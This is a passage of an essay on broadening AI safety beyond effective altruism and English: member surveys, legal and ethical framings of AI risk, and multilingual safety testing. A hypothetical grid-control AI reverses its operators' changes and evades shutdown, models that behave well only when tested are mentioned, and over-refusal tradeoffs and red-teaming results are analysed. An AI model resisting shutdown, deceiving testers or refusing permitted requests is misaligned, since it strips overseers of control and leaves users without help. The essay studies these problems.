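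Lazar, Nelson and Gebru all worked in rich English-speaking countries, so their objections aren't evidence of what researchers in Lagos or Jakarta think. AlgorithmWatch in Berlin has taken a similar position to Lazar and Nelson's. The warnings about China from Todd and one of his commenters are almost the only evidence about suspicion of foreign influence.

### What members say in surveys

Effective altruists regularly survey their own members. The 2024 results give a rough idea of where the movement has succeeded:

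| Where respondents lived | Share of respondents | Highly engaged | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 24% | 6.9 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 41% | 7.0 |
| Rest of Europe | 32% | 28% | 7.4 |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 25% | Not given |

Canada and Australia make up almost nine percentage points of the last row. Low- and middle-income countries together provided about 7% of respondents, and roughly half of those lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. Very few respondents lived in Southeast Asia, Africa or the Middle East.

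Effective altruists outside the United States don't seem less committed than Americans. That may be a change, because Rethink Priorities' *Geographic Distribution of EAs* found in 2019 that members outside the United States and Europe were the most likely to report little or no engagement. The comparison is loose, though, since the 2019 figure counts the least engaged members and the other counts the most engaged. Oxford partly explains Britain's high figure, as 72% of respondents there put themselves in the top category.

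Members' opinions about causes differed little by country. Members in Britain and the rest of Europe rated AI risk somewhat higher than members in the United States or elsewhere. The difference between Britain and the United States in support for longtermist causes was only about a fifth of the usual spread within each country.

Local groups may be a large part of the attraction outside the hubs. Only 22% of American respondents and 26% of British ones belonged to a group, compared with 40% to 80% in many other countries. However, group leaders often encourage their members to take the survey, which raises those percentages. The survey also misses everyone who looked at the movement and left, the people who could say what repelled them. It shows little about nationality, since about a third of British respondents came from another country.

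### What AI researchers say in surveys

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI venues, a sample that includes many more people outside the movement. Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The medians for those with degrees from North America and Europe were both 5%.

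This result is evidence against the idea that fear of AI is peculiarly Western, but it doesn't show that Asian researchers are twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers. If 49% of one group and 51% of another answered 10%, and everybody else answered 5%, the medians would also be 5% and 10%. Another question in the same survey asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. The Asian and North American groups both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, while the Asian group gave a higher probability to an extremely good one, 15% compared with 10%.

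"Asia" also groups together people as different as a Chinese engineer who now works in California, a professor in Tehran and a student in Tokyo. Only 15% of the people invited took part, and those in Asia were slightly less likely to respond than others.

Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by its lead researcher, responds to doubts about the survey's methods. The team offered participants $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which should have limited how many people joined because they feared AI. Only 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so the work seems to have far more supporters than the movement has members.

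The gap between the movement's leaders and ordinary AI researchers looks larger than the gap between regions. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A researcher in Bangalore who says 10% may be closer to a colleague in Toronto than either is to those leaders. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders answered more than two years after the researchers did, and about all causes rather than AI alone.

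### Has the field dropped the label?

By 2026 people could spend a whole career in AI safety without calling themselves effective altruists. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes opened in several countries, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. An engineer at a government institute in Canada, for example, does not need a grant from the effective altruism movement.

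Name changes are weaker evidence of distance from effective altruism. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, but neither name mentions effective altruism, and the funder was paying for translations of the movement's texts that year. Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, which is not the same as moving away from effective altruism. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in a 2025 interview that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism". Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* notes that she is married to Karnofsky, one of the movement's founders.

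Gizmodo, drawing on reporting by the Financial Times, describes record levels of funding for effective altruism. The head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, said it had "more than recovered" from the FTX collapse. Analysts expect Anthropic's philanthropic owners and staff to add about $15 billion a year to American giving if the company goes public. Critics who objected to the movement's rich donors in 2022 would have even more reason to object now.

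Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement has to reach people beyond its insiders. No one knows whether playing down the effective altruism label has helped. The share of effective altruists living in the United States and Britain had been falling for years, but the decline seems to have slowed or stopped since 2022. This can't settle the question, because someone who entered AI safety through a government institute and never considered herself an effective altruist would have no reason to fill in the effective altruism survey.

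## What changes when AI risk is put in other moral and legal terms?

A human rights lawyer in Strasbourg and a development official in Nairobi could both worry about an AI system that nobody can control. They would probably describe the problem differently from a MATS fellow, and the description affects who has to act and on what evidence. Treaties, official strategies and works of philosophy show fairly clearly what each description includes. There is much less evidence that changing the description brings people into AI safety.

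### One failure, four descriptions

Suppose the public power company in an East African country leases an AI system from a firm in California. During shortages, the system decides which districts lose electricity. The engineers set it to spare districts with hospitals, but overnight it reverses the change. When they try to switch it off, it keeps running on servers they can't reach.

An AI safety researcher would say that the system isn't corrigible. The blackouts might worry her less than what a far more capable system could do if it resisted in the same way. People who start from other traditions would see the case roughly like this:

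| Vocabulary | Who owes what to whom | What triggers action | Proof needed | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | The state owes people protection and a remedy | A possible effect on someone's rights | A credible effect, weighed by severity and probability | Military systems and most unreleased ones |
| Precaution | Regulators owe the public protection, and developers may owe evidence of safety | A serious danger that scientists can't yet measure | More than conjecture, less than certainty | The chance that a system deceives its testers |
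| Development | Governments owe citizens the benefits of AI, and richer countries and firms owe access | Exclusion, dependence, or damage to jobs and services | Effects on people's lives | A system that escapes everyone's control, including its maker's |
| Relational ethics | People owe one another the care that fits their relationship or role | A damaged relationship or a neglected role | The experience of the people involved | The number of people at risk |

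### Rights and remedies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The treaty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), commits governments to effective remedies when the use of AI leads to human rights violations. People affected by a decision should get enough information to contest it and be able to complain to an authority. In the example, a dialysis patient whose clinic lost power could ask what part the system had played. Corrigibility doesn't give her that right, because it concerns only the system and the people in charge of it.

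The treaty's explanatory report also comes close to describing corrigibility. It recommends that human oversight include, where appropriate, built-in constraints that the system can't override, and that the system respond to its human operator (Council of Europe, 2024). It also recommends that the people overseeing the system have the training and authority to do so. This addition is useful because an obedient system is no safer if the engineer on duty has no authority to switch it off. But the passage omits corrigibility's requirement that a system not deceive its operators, and the report isn't an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

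Governments must consider how severe and how probable an impact is. The report adds how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it, so a lawyer could argue that a permanent loss of control deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The report also suggests that testing may include access for independent auditors. Giulia, the law professor in Bologna, could build on this without predicting how many faults her inspectors would find.

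However, much of what worries AI safety researchers falls outside the treaty. It doesn't apply to national defense, and governments may exempt activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception would presumably cover a laboratory whose model escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers, but it might not cover one that was quietly training a dangerous model.

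Governments must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights. Such a measure would work for the power company, which could stop using the system to plan blackouts. It would work less well for a model that is running on somebody else's servers, because by then nobody is using the model, so there is no use to ban or suspend.

The treaty isn't in force yet. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and only the European Union had ratified it by October 2026, having done so that May (Council of Europe, 2026). In October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed from outside Europe. No African country has signed, and neither has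 China or India, so the treaty has made a poor start as the "globally applicable legal framework" described in its preamble.

People who work on human rights disagree about how much the treaty should demand of companies. The treaty treats a private firm acting for a public authority like the authority itself, so the Californian firm would be covered if its customer's government had joined. For other private firms, governments only have to "address" the risks and may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these firms, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

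In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the treaty's approach to covering public and private actors to its negotiation within the Council of Europe. A committee of the Council's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, considered criticism from outside groups and proposed improvements to the draft. The treaty's supporters and critics could therefore both claim to speak for human rights.

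### Precaution and the burden of proof

A rights lawyer needs someone whose rights are at stake before acting, but a regulator who relies on the precautionary principle can act earlier, once scientists have identified a danger, even if they can't yet say how likely it is.

The European Union's treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment, but in 2000 the European Commission explained how to apply it to human, animal and plant health as well. Officials should first identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it. If the risk remains uncertain, officials may act, but they should keep their measures proportionate, weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, and revise the measures as evidence comes in.

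European judges have also set a minimum for the evidence authorities need before they act. In 2002 they upheld a ban on feeding animals an antibiotic that officials feared would breed drug-resistant bacteria, but they held that authorities can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. By that standard, an experiment in which a model resisted being switched off would be much more useful to a regulator than the paperclip maximizer thought experiment.

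People who accept the precautionary principle disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

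Suppose tests put the chance that a new model will resist shutdown between 1% and 20%. A court that required proof that harm was more likely than not would let the developer release the model. Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, a regulator could order cheap safeguards. Under the Wingspread version, the developer would have to delay the release until it could show that the model was safe.

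Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because doing nothing carries risks too. If the AI system would have prevented blackouts, delaying it could lead to deaths. An AI safety researcher might reply that her country can end a delay whenever it likes, but can't recall a system that has copied itself abroad. This is a good argument for giving extra weight to irreversible harm, but it doesn't determine whether to delay the system, because a patient's death in a blackout is also irreversible.

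The principle has another weakness when applied to AI. Regulators should relax their measures when the evidence becomes more reassuring, but a system that behaves well only during tests would also supply reassuring evidence. Toxicologists don't have this problem with pesticides, which can't detect that they are being tested.

### Development and dependence

Many governments worry first that their citizens will miss the benefits of AI. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the organization's executive council adopted, puts farming, health care and education among its priorities. Its main list of risks includes water use, biased systems, lost jobs, a widening gap in access, and the appropriation of indigenous knowledge. It also warns that English-language AI models threaten African languages and cultures.

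The list doesn't include a system that its operators can't correct. The African Union describes safe and secure AI mainly as keeping out unauthorized and malicious people, preventing data breaches, and responding quickly when they occur. The power company's system could meet that description because nobody has broken into it.

This omission doesn't seem to be due to a lack of contact with Western safety work. The strategy cites a British government paper for several threats, including attacks on computer systems and dangers to critical infrastructure. That paper was an annex to a longer British discussion of advanced AI, which also covered loss of control, but the strategy leaves that risk out. Perhaps the drafters thought it too remote or had more urgent problems to fit in.

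But the African Union warns that AI from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, a problem that a safety researcher could easily miss. Suppose the Californian firm still has a working off switch. The power company's engineers would still need the foreign firm's permission to control their own electricity supply, and the firm might be slow to answer or have other priorities. The researcher might overlook this and say that people can correct the system because the switch works.

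The strategy also gives people who worry about loss of control several places to raise it. It calls for African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI, a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and a center of excellence on the subject. A researcher in Nairobi could propose a study of whether public utilities can shut down the AI systems they lease, and justify it with a reason her ministry had already accepted.

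Governments that put development first differ in how much emphasis they give to risk. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk". It has a short section on "Secure and Trusted AI" and uses the word "voluntary" ten times, mostly about its own initiatives. The African Union, by contrast, wants governments to assess AI systems before and after introducing them, to see how they affect women and other vulnerable groups.

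IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organizations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration by February 21 and that three more soon followed. The endorsers included the United States and China. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many people had hoped the summit would help countries other than those two shape the technology, and some left with mixed feelings because it produced more investment than binding commitments.

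### Community and roles

Ubuntu is a southern African idea often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". The African Union includes it among the values that AI should respect, and explains it as respecting the community over the individual. African philosophers disagree about that priority. Ifeanyi Menkiti, from Nigeria, argued in 1984 that in African thought the community defines who is a person. Kwame Gyekye, from Ghana, answered that individuals also have their own moral standing and rights. If most districts benefited from the uncontrollable system and wanted to keep it, people in the districts that lost power would have a stronger case under Gyekye's view than under Menkiti's.

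Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who has long worked in South Africa, proposed an interpretation of ubuntu in which actions are right when they promote harmony. By harmony he means, roughly, that people share a way of life and care about one another's wellbeing. On that account, the power company and its supplier arguably wrong the residents just by putting them under a system that is accountable to nobody. The residents wouldn't need to show that a catastrophe was likely, or even that the system had made bad decisions.

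Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher, describes a community that includes the dead and people not yet born. This provides a reason to protect future generations without the longtermist step of multiplying their number by a tiny probability. But it doesn't help much in deciding how to divide resources between AI and malaria.

Outsiders should be careful about borrowing the word "ubuntu". Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in 2013 that ubuntu had become a project of elites and no longer suited the way people live. A safety organization that adds the word to an otherwise unchanged presentation in Johannesburg may be speaking to people who are tired of hearing politicians use it.

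Confucian role ethics starts from roles such as parent, child, ruler and minister. The American scholars Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont developed it as a reading of Confucius, while other scholars read him as mainly concerned with virtue. In the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings, Confucius tells a duke that good government means the ruler acting as a ruler and the minister as a minister. Under role ethics, the developer and the power company would each have failed in their roles, whatever the system's goals were.

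Confucian writers also expect a good minister to object when the ruler is wrong. This resembles what engineers want from a corrigible system, which may argue against a shutdown but shouldn't prevent it. The comparison fits less well with Mencius, a later Confucian. He told a king that ministers from the ruling family should depose a ruler who made grave mistakes and repeatedly refused to listen, and that other ministers should resign.

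An AI system with the powers of the first kind of minister would be what safety researchers fear. Anyone who wants Confucian support for corrigibility would have to argue that an AI system is at most the second kind of minister.

### Do different words bring in different people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the common worry that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments published in 2025, they showed news headlines about AI to a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about those immediate harms.

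Experiments in the United States and Britain count against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. But they didn't compare the language of extinction with the language of rights or development, or examine whether anyone changed what they worked on. Comparable experiments in other countries are hard to find.

International summits offer a rough comparison. The declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three African countries endorsed it: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. India's declaration, which emphasized sharing AI's benefits, had 12 African endorsers in the embassy's list, though Nigeria wasn't among them. But Britain invited a small group of countries and India invited a very large one, so the African share of endorsing countries rose only from 11% to 14%. The guest list may have mattered more than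 the wording, and India's declaration was easy to endorse because it required so little.

There is better evidence that institutions will take up AI risk in their own terms. The African Union's planned conference is one example. Another is the Council of Europe's human rights treaty, which lists the declaration from the British summit, with its warning about catastrophic harm from AI, among the texts that inspired it. These cases show that the vocabularies can mix, but not that a ministry or funder refused the subject in one vocabulary and accepted it in another.

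A funder could test this fairly cheaply by sending a call for proposals on AI systems that resist correction to 200 university departments in Africa and Asia. Half of them, chosen at random, would receive a version about public services and accountability. If 20 departments applied in one group and 10 in the other, the difference would be only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, so a larger trial would be better. The funder should also check whether the proposals address systems that resist correction.

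### Agreement without the same reasons

In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi Zeng and three colleagues argued that people often underestimate how much distrust between East Asia and the West over AI comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement about values. They also said that people can agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the principles behind it, and don't need common standards for every use of AI. They recommended translating important documents and exchanging researchers.

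Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, warned the same year that governments could use cultural differences as an excuse. An official might justify surveillance that many local people oppose by saying that privacy isn't a local value. Wong also thought that supporters of human rights had paid too little attention to cultural disagreement. His warning about governments applies especially to the relational vocabularies, because someone has to decide who speaks for the community.

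Events since 2020 have partly supported that year's optimism. The Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety signed the same statements, presumably for different reasons. The New Delhi Declaration is weaker evidence, because the United States and China endorsed a text that both can easily follow.

### Does the catastrophe survive?

Someone who fears extinction could object that restating AI risk in these terms keeps the easier parts of the problem but drops loss of control, which matters most. The African Union's list of risks supports this objection, as do the Council of Europe's exemptions for defense and most research. A safety researcher who describes risk in terms of rights to get a meeting with a ministry may spend the next two years on decisions about welfare benefits and never return to loss of control.

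European law shows that catastrophic risk needn't disappear when AI risk is put in other terms. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but one of its recitals also mentions problems of control over advanced models. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for companies that build the most capable models names loss of control as a risk they must assess. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. Catastrophic risk seems to stay in texts that use a new vocabulary only when someone who cares about it helps draft them.

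The other objection is that putting AI risk in these terms is marketing. A campaigner who already wants a pause in AI development could defend it as a matter of human rights in Strasbourg and of ubuntu in Johannesburg without letting either tradition affect what she wants, and listeners would be right to distrust her.

We should be able to tell whether she is sincere, because the four vocabularies sometimes require things that AI safety researchers haven't asked for. Suppose the Californian firm fixes the power system so that it obeys every command. The system is now corrigible, but the dialysis patient is still entitled to an explanation, the government still has reason to want an off switch in its own country, and the residents can still ask why nobody consulted them. Someone who cites the Framework Convention to demand human oversight should also support the patient's complaint, even if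 it takes time away from work on preventing extinction.

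## Is multilingual safety a way into the field?

Few AI safety researchers speak Vietnamese, and some model failures appear only in Vietnamese. Developers train and test language models for safety mostly in English, and much, but not all, of that training carries over to other languages. A model may refuse dangerous requests less reliably in Swahili than in English, or answer a question about Korean manners by American standards. People whose first language isn't English have an advantage in finding and fixing these failures.

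Researchers have also concentrated on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main natural language processing conferences and their workshops. English-only papers outnumbered papers on other languages by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. That gap would have widened even if the shares had stayed the same, because the field was growing. But even Chinese, which has plenty of text and researchers, got only about a tenth as much attention as English.

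These measurements come from AI research. There is much less evidence about careers, because no one seems to have tracked what jobs people who do this work got later.

### Two ways to fail

A simple measure of the problem is the safety gap:

gap = (% unsafe answers in the other language) − (% unsafe answers in English)

Comparisons of how often a model gives unsafe answers in different languages should use the same set of harmful requests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, on 75 such requests in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog, and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. Across the five other languages, which also included Hindi and Yoruba, 35 of 375 answers were unsafe, a rate 9.3 percentage points higher than in English. Chance could explain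 the difference between Tagalog and English, but it is a much less likely explanation for the total.

A developer can close the safety gap and still make the model worse. Suppose a company tests a model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless questions in each language, finds a gap in Swahili, and makes the model more cautious there:

| | English | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful questions | 4 (2%) | 20 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
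| Refusals of harmless questions | 10 (5%) | 12 (6%) | 60 (30%) |
| Safety gap | – | 8 points | 0 points |
| Gap in wrongful refusals | – | 1 point | 25 points |

The change closes the safety gap, but a nurse in Mombasa who asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller may now get no answer. If one real question in 100 is harmful, then for every 10,000 questions the change prevents eight unsafe answers and causes 2,376 extra refusals. That could be a good trade if the eight answers would have helped someone build a weapon, but clearly not if they would have helped someone pirate a film.

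Models refuse harmless questions more often in some languages than in others. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a Llama model was tested on harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones, and it refused 20.8% of those in Bengali and 5.9% of those in Chinese. After extra safety training in many languages, it refused 1.1% in Bengali and none in Chinese. Low-resource languages don't always fare worse, though. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study that found no clear difference in wrongful refusals between English and African languages.

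A model can also reply with nonsense, which is neither unsafe nor a proper refusal. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately. Among 27 local models, those with fewer unsafe answers tended to give more of these replies (correlation of −0.81). Some of these models probably looked safe because they hadn't understood the question.

An average across languages can also hide a bad result. If a model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time in nine languages and 31% of the time in a tenth, the average is only 4%. Yong and colleagues suggest also looking at the result for the worst language.

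### Two international tests

Governments have organized two large tests that relied on people who knew the languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other government offices. The other was a regional exercise run by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the results. (Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures.)

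| | Joint government test | Singapore's regional exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK | 54 experts from nine Asian countries in person, then 308 people online |
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu | English, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai and Vietnamese, plus Tamil online |
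| Harms | Privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and attempts to trick the model | Cultural bias, such as stereotypes about gender, religion, region or class |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and SEA-LION |
| Main result | Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of English | 69.4% of the biased answers found in person came from prompts in regional languages |

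In the joint test, human reviewers judged on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and 73.7% of the other's. Both models did worst when the prompts tried to trick them. On privacy, both did worse in English than in some other languages, trailing the best language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other, so the safety gap can be negative. Most results came from a single run, few people checked each language, and some languages had only part of the test.

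Singapore's figure of 69.4% is harder to interpret because it is a share of the failures, not a failure rate. If participants had tried about 2.3 times as many prompts in regional languages as in English, the models' failure rate would have been the same in both. IMDA also warns that the participants' language skills influenced the result.

In Singapore, the organizers asked participants to behave like ordinary users, and 86.1% of the biased answers took only one prompt. Flattering questions were especially effective at eliciting bias. A model might avoid saying which South Korean province has the ugliest people but readily name the one with the prettiest. Tests that looked only for insults would have missed this bias.

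### Have newer models closed the gap?

When *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models in ten languages, ChatGPT did much worse outside English. The best models have since improved a lot. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 for safety in English and across four languages. The other 12 models averaged 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone, though two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher.

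The comparison slightly understates the differences, because the four-language average includes English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so it averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. A perfect score may also mean the test has become too easy for the best models. Four languages are also a small sample.

Developers can't rely on English training to close the rest of the gap. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) worked with 12 European languages and found that training a model to refuse in English alone wasn't enough to make it safe in the others, even for the same kinds of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering the model's scores on a test of general knowledge.

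These results are good for users, but they make one easy research project less valuable. A student who translates an English test into Thai and runs it on a leading model may find nothing. There is probably more to discover in smaller models, in languages with little text, and in problems that nobody would think of in English.

### The poem and the bouquet

Translated tests can go wrong even if every word is translated correctly. In the joint test, Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. But Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so a Canadian could copy the poem legally. A model that refused, wrongly treating the copying as illegal, would still have passed the test.

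Choi and colleagues started with local customs instead. They used LLMs to suggest sensitive subjects in ten countries and write requests about them, and native speakers chose the best ones. In each request, the problem is a small detail in a larger task. A French request in that style might be for help planning a colleague's farewell lunch, with a budget, a seating plan and a bouquet of chrysanthemums. French people associate chrysanthemums with death, so a good assistant would mention the association.

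| | Translated item | Locally written item |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Copyright in *The Waste Land* | Chrysanthemums for a colleague |
| What the model should do | Refuse to help with a violation | Help with the lunch and warn about the flowers |
| What an outsider may miss | The copyright has expired in Canada | The flowers suggest a funeral |
| Can it show a gap with English? | Yes, if the law is the same | No, because an American version has no taboo to notice |

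The last row describes a disadvantage of local tests. The safety gap compares answers to the same request, so it can't be measured for the chrysanthemum item, which has no proper English counterpart. Choi and colleagues instead measured how often replies identified the problem, counting only those that addressed the task. Researchers therefore need translated items to compare languages and local items to find what translation leaves out.

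Slurs are another problem for translators. The Swahili word *madoadoa* means "spots", but some Kenyans have used it for members of other ethnic groups they wanted to drive out, and in 2022 a government commission listed it as hate speech. Translating an English test into Swahili would not produce this word. Someone who checked a model's Swahili answers by machine-translating them into English might see only a harmless remark about spots.

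Native speakers can also be wrong. A 25-year-old Parisian may not care that chrysanthemums are associated with funerals in France. *XL-SafetyBench* had only two reviewers for each country. The two nearly always agreed about whether an item was valid, but only moderately about which items were best. A researcher who asks two people what a whole country finds offensive may end up with a list of stereotypes.

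### When the grader is wrong

Most tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers often have another LLM grade them. In the joint test, the automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. These disagreement rates are about as large as the differences between languages that the test was meant to measure. If the grader's errors mostly go in one direction, they could create an apparent safety gap between languages or hide a real one.

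The grader disagreed with people more often in French (8.3%) than in Swahili (no more than 5%), so a shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers also noticed that the models often avoided a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it can sound rude. A grader that looks for "I can't help with that" may miss a polite refusal. The grader also missed a plain refusal in Swahili, marking an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

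Human checks only help if the checkers can read the original answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that people agreed with GPT-4o's grades more than 97% of the time, but they read English machine translations of the answers. Their agreement shows that the grades were consistent with the translations, but a mistranslated insult would have misled both the people and GPT-4o.

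### Who does the work, and who pays?

Much of this work happens outside the field's hubs. Yong and colleagues were at Brown University and Cohere Labs, the research arm of a Canadian company. *XL-SafetyBench* had contributors at Microsoft, BMW, South Korea's AI safety institute, Ankara University and an Indian law firm. Krasnodębska works at NASK, a research institute in Warsaw. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency, for work on the joint test. A newcomer could plausibly find such an employer without moving to Berkeley or joining the effective altruism movement.

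Judging by these affiliations, universities, governments and companies pay for much of the research through salaries. Safety fellowships have supported at least some of it, including *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), which came out of the ERA:AI Fellowship. No one seems to have worked out the total funding or how much of it comes from the philanthropists who support AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* mentions proposals for a Multilingual AI Fund, which has no money yet.

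Newcomers can start with few resources. The test of the small Llama model in six languages took about two hours on a consumer computer. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) offers a plan for students and early-career researchers in the Global South who have little computing power or labelled data. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures how often open models refuse harmful requests in Somali and English, followed a pilot with only 15 prompts in five languages. Its single author wrote the software with a lot of help from an LLM, but still needed a Somali test set that a native speaker had checked.

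A project like this also gives an applicant something to show an employer and a good reason to contact a researcher whose recommendation might help them get a job.

### Researcher or annotator?

The clearest danger is that people get hired for their language and never for their ideas. Annotators label a model's answers according to someone else's instructions. The work requires judgment, but an annotator who works through a contractor may never speak to the researchers, and so leaves without a reference or a publication. *XL-SafetyBench* had 20 native-speaker annotators, of whom ten were co-authors and ten were freelancers. All had lived in their country for at least 15 years and had a degree and relevant expertise, so qualifications alone don't explain the difference in credit, though the freelancers may have preferred a short paid job.

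*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about whole communities, because researchers may collect data in their languages without asking what the speakers want. Singapore's exercise gave local experts more influence by letting them help decide which biases to test. India added caste, and South Korea added physical appearance.

Another worry is that this work may have lower status. Yong and colleagues found that papers only about languages other than English were 46% more likely to appear in workshops, which usually carry less prestige than the main conferences. Reviewers' biased remarks about non-English papers suggest that prejudice may be part of the reason. Workshops do have advantages for newcomers, who can get into them more easily and meet people there. The subject also doesn't rule out a prominent place, since Yong and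 colleagues presented their own review in the main program of EMNLP, one of the leading conferences.

Those figures describe natural language processing, and there don't seem to be any on how AI safety's leaders rank multilingual work. People who hold the narrow view of the field have more reason to value this work when it tests safeguards against weapons, though they could reasonably say that a model's politeness in France has little to do with catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) treats languages other than English as part of testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and serious cyber risks. The Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, so at least some large employers have a use for this expertise.

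Work on neglected languages can also correct general claims about how models work. An earlier study had reported that the internal pattern associated with refusal was much the same across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that this was only partly true. The pattern carried over well from languages in which the model had learned to refuse, but not from those in which it had barely learned to. Tests on well-resourced languages alone would have given researchers no reason to doubt the original claim.

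Linh could find such a question in Vietnamese grammar. Vietnamese speakers choose their words for "I" and "you" according to age and relationship. She could give a model the same false claim about a medicine twice, once as an older man who calls himself *bác* and the model *cháu*, and once as a younger woman who calls herself *em*. If the model corrected the woman but agreed with the man, Linh would have found a form of sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear) that an English test could easily miss.

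*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that existing multilingual tests overlook cases like this because they only check whether a model refuses. Even researchers who never plan to work on Vietnamese would have reason to read Linh's results, since a model that defers to elders might also defer to the people meant to check it. If someone else had thought of the question and hired Linh to label the answers, she would have used the same knowledge of Vietnamese but might have gained only an hourly wage.
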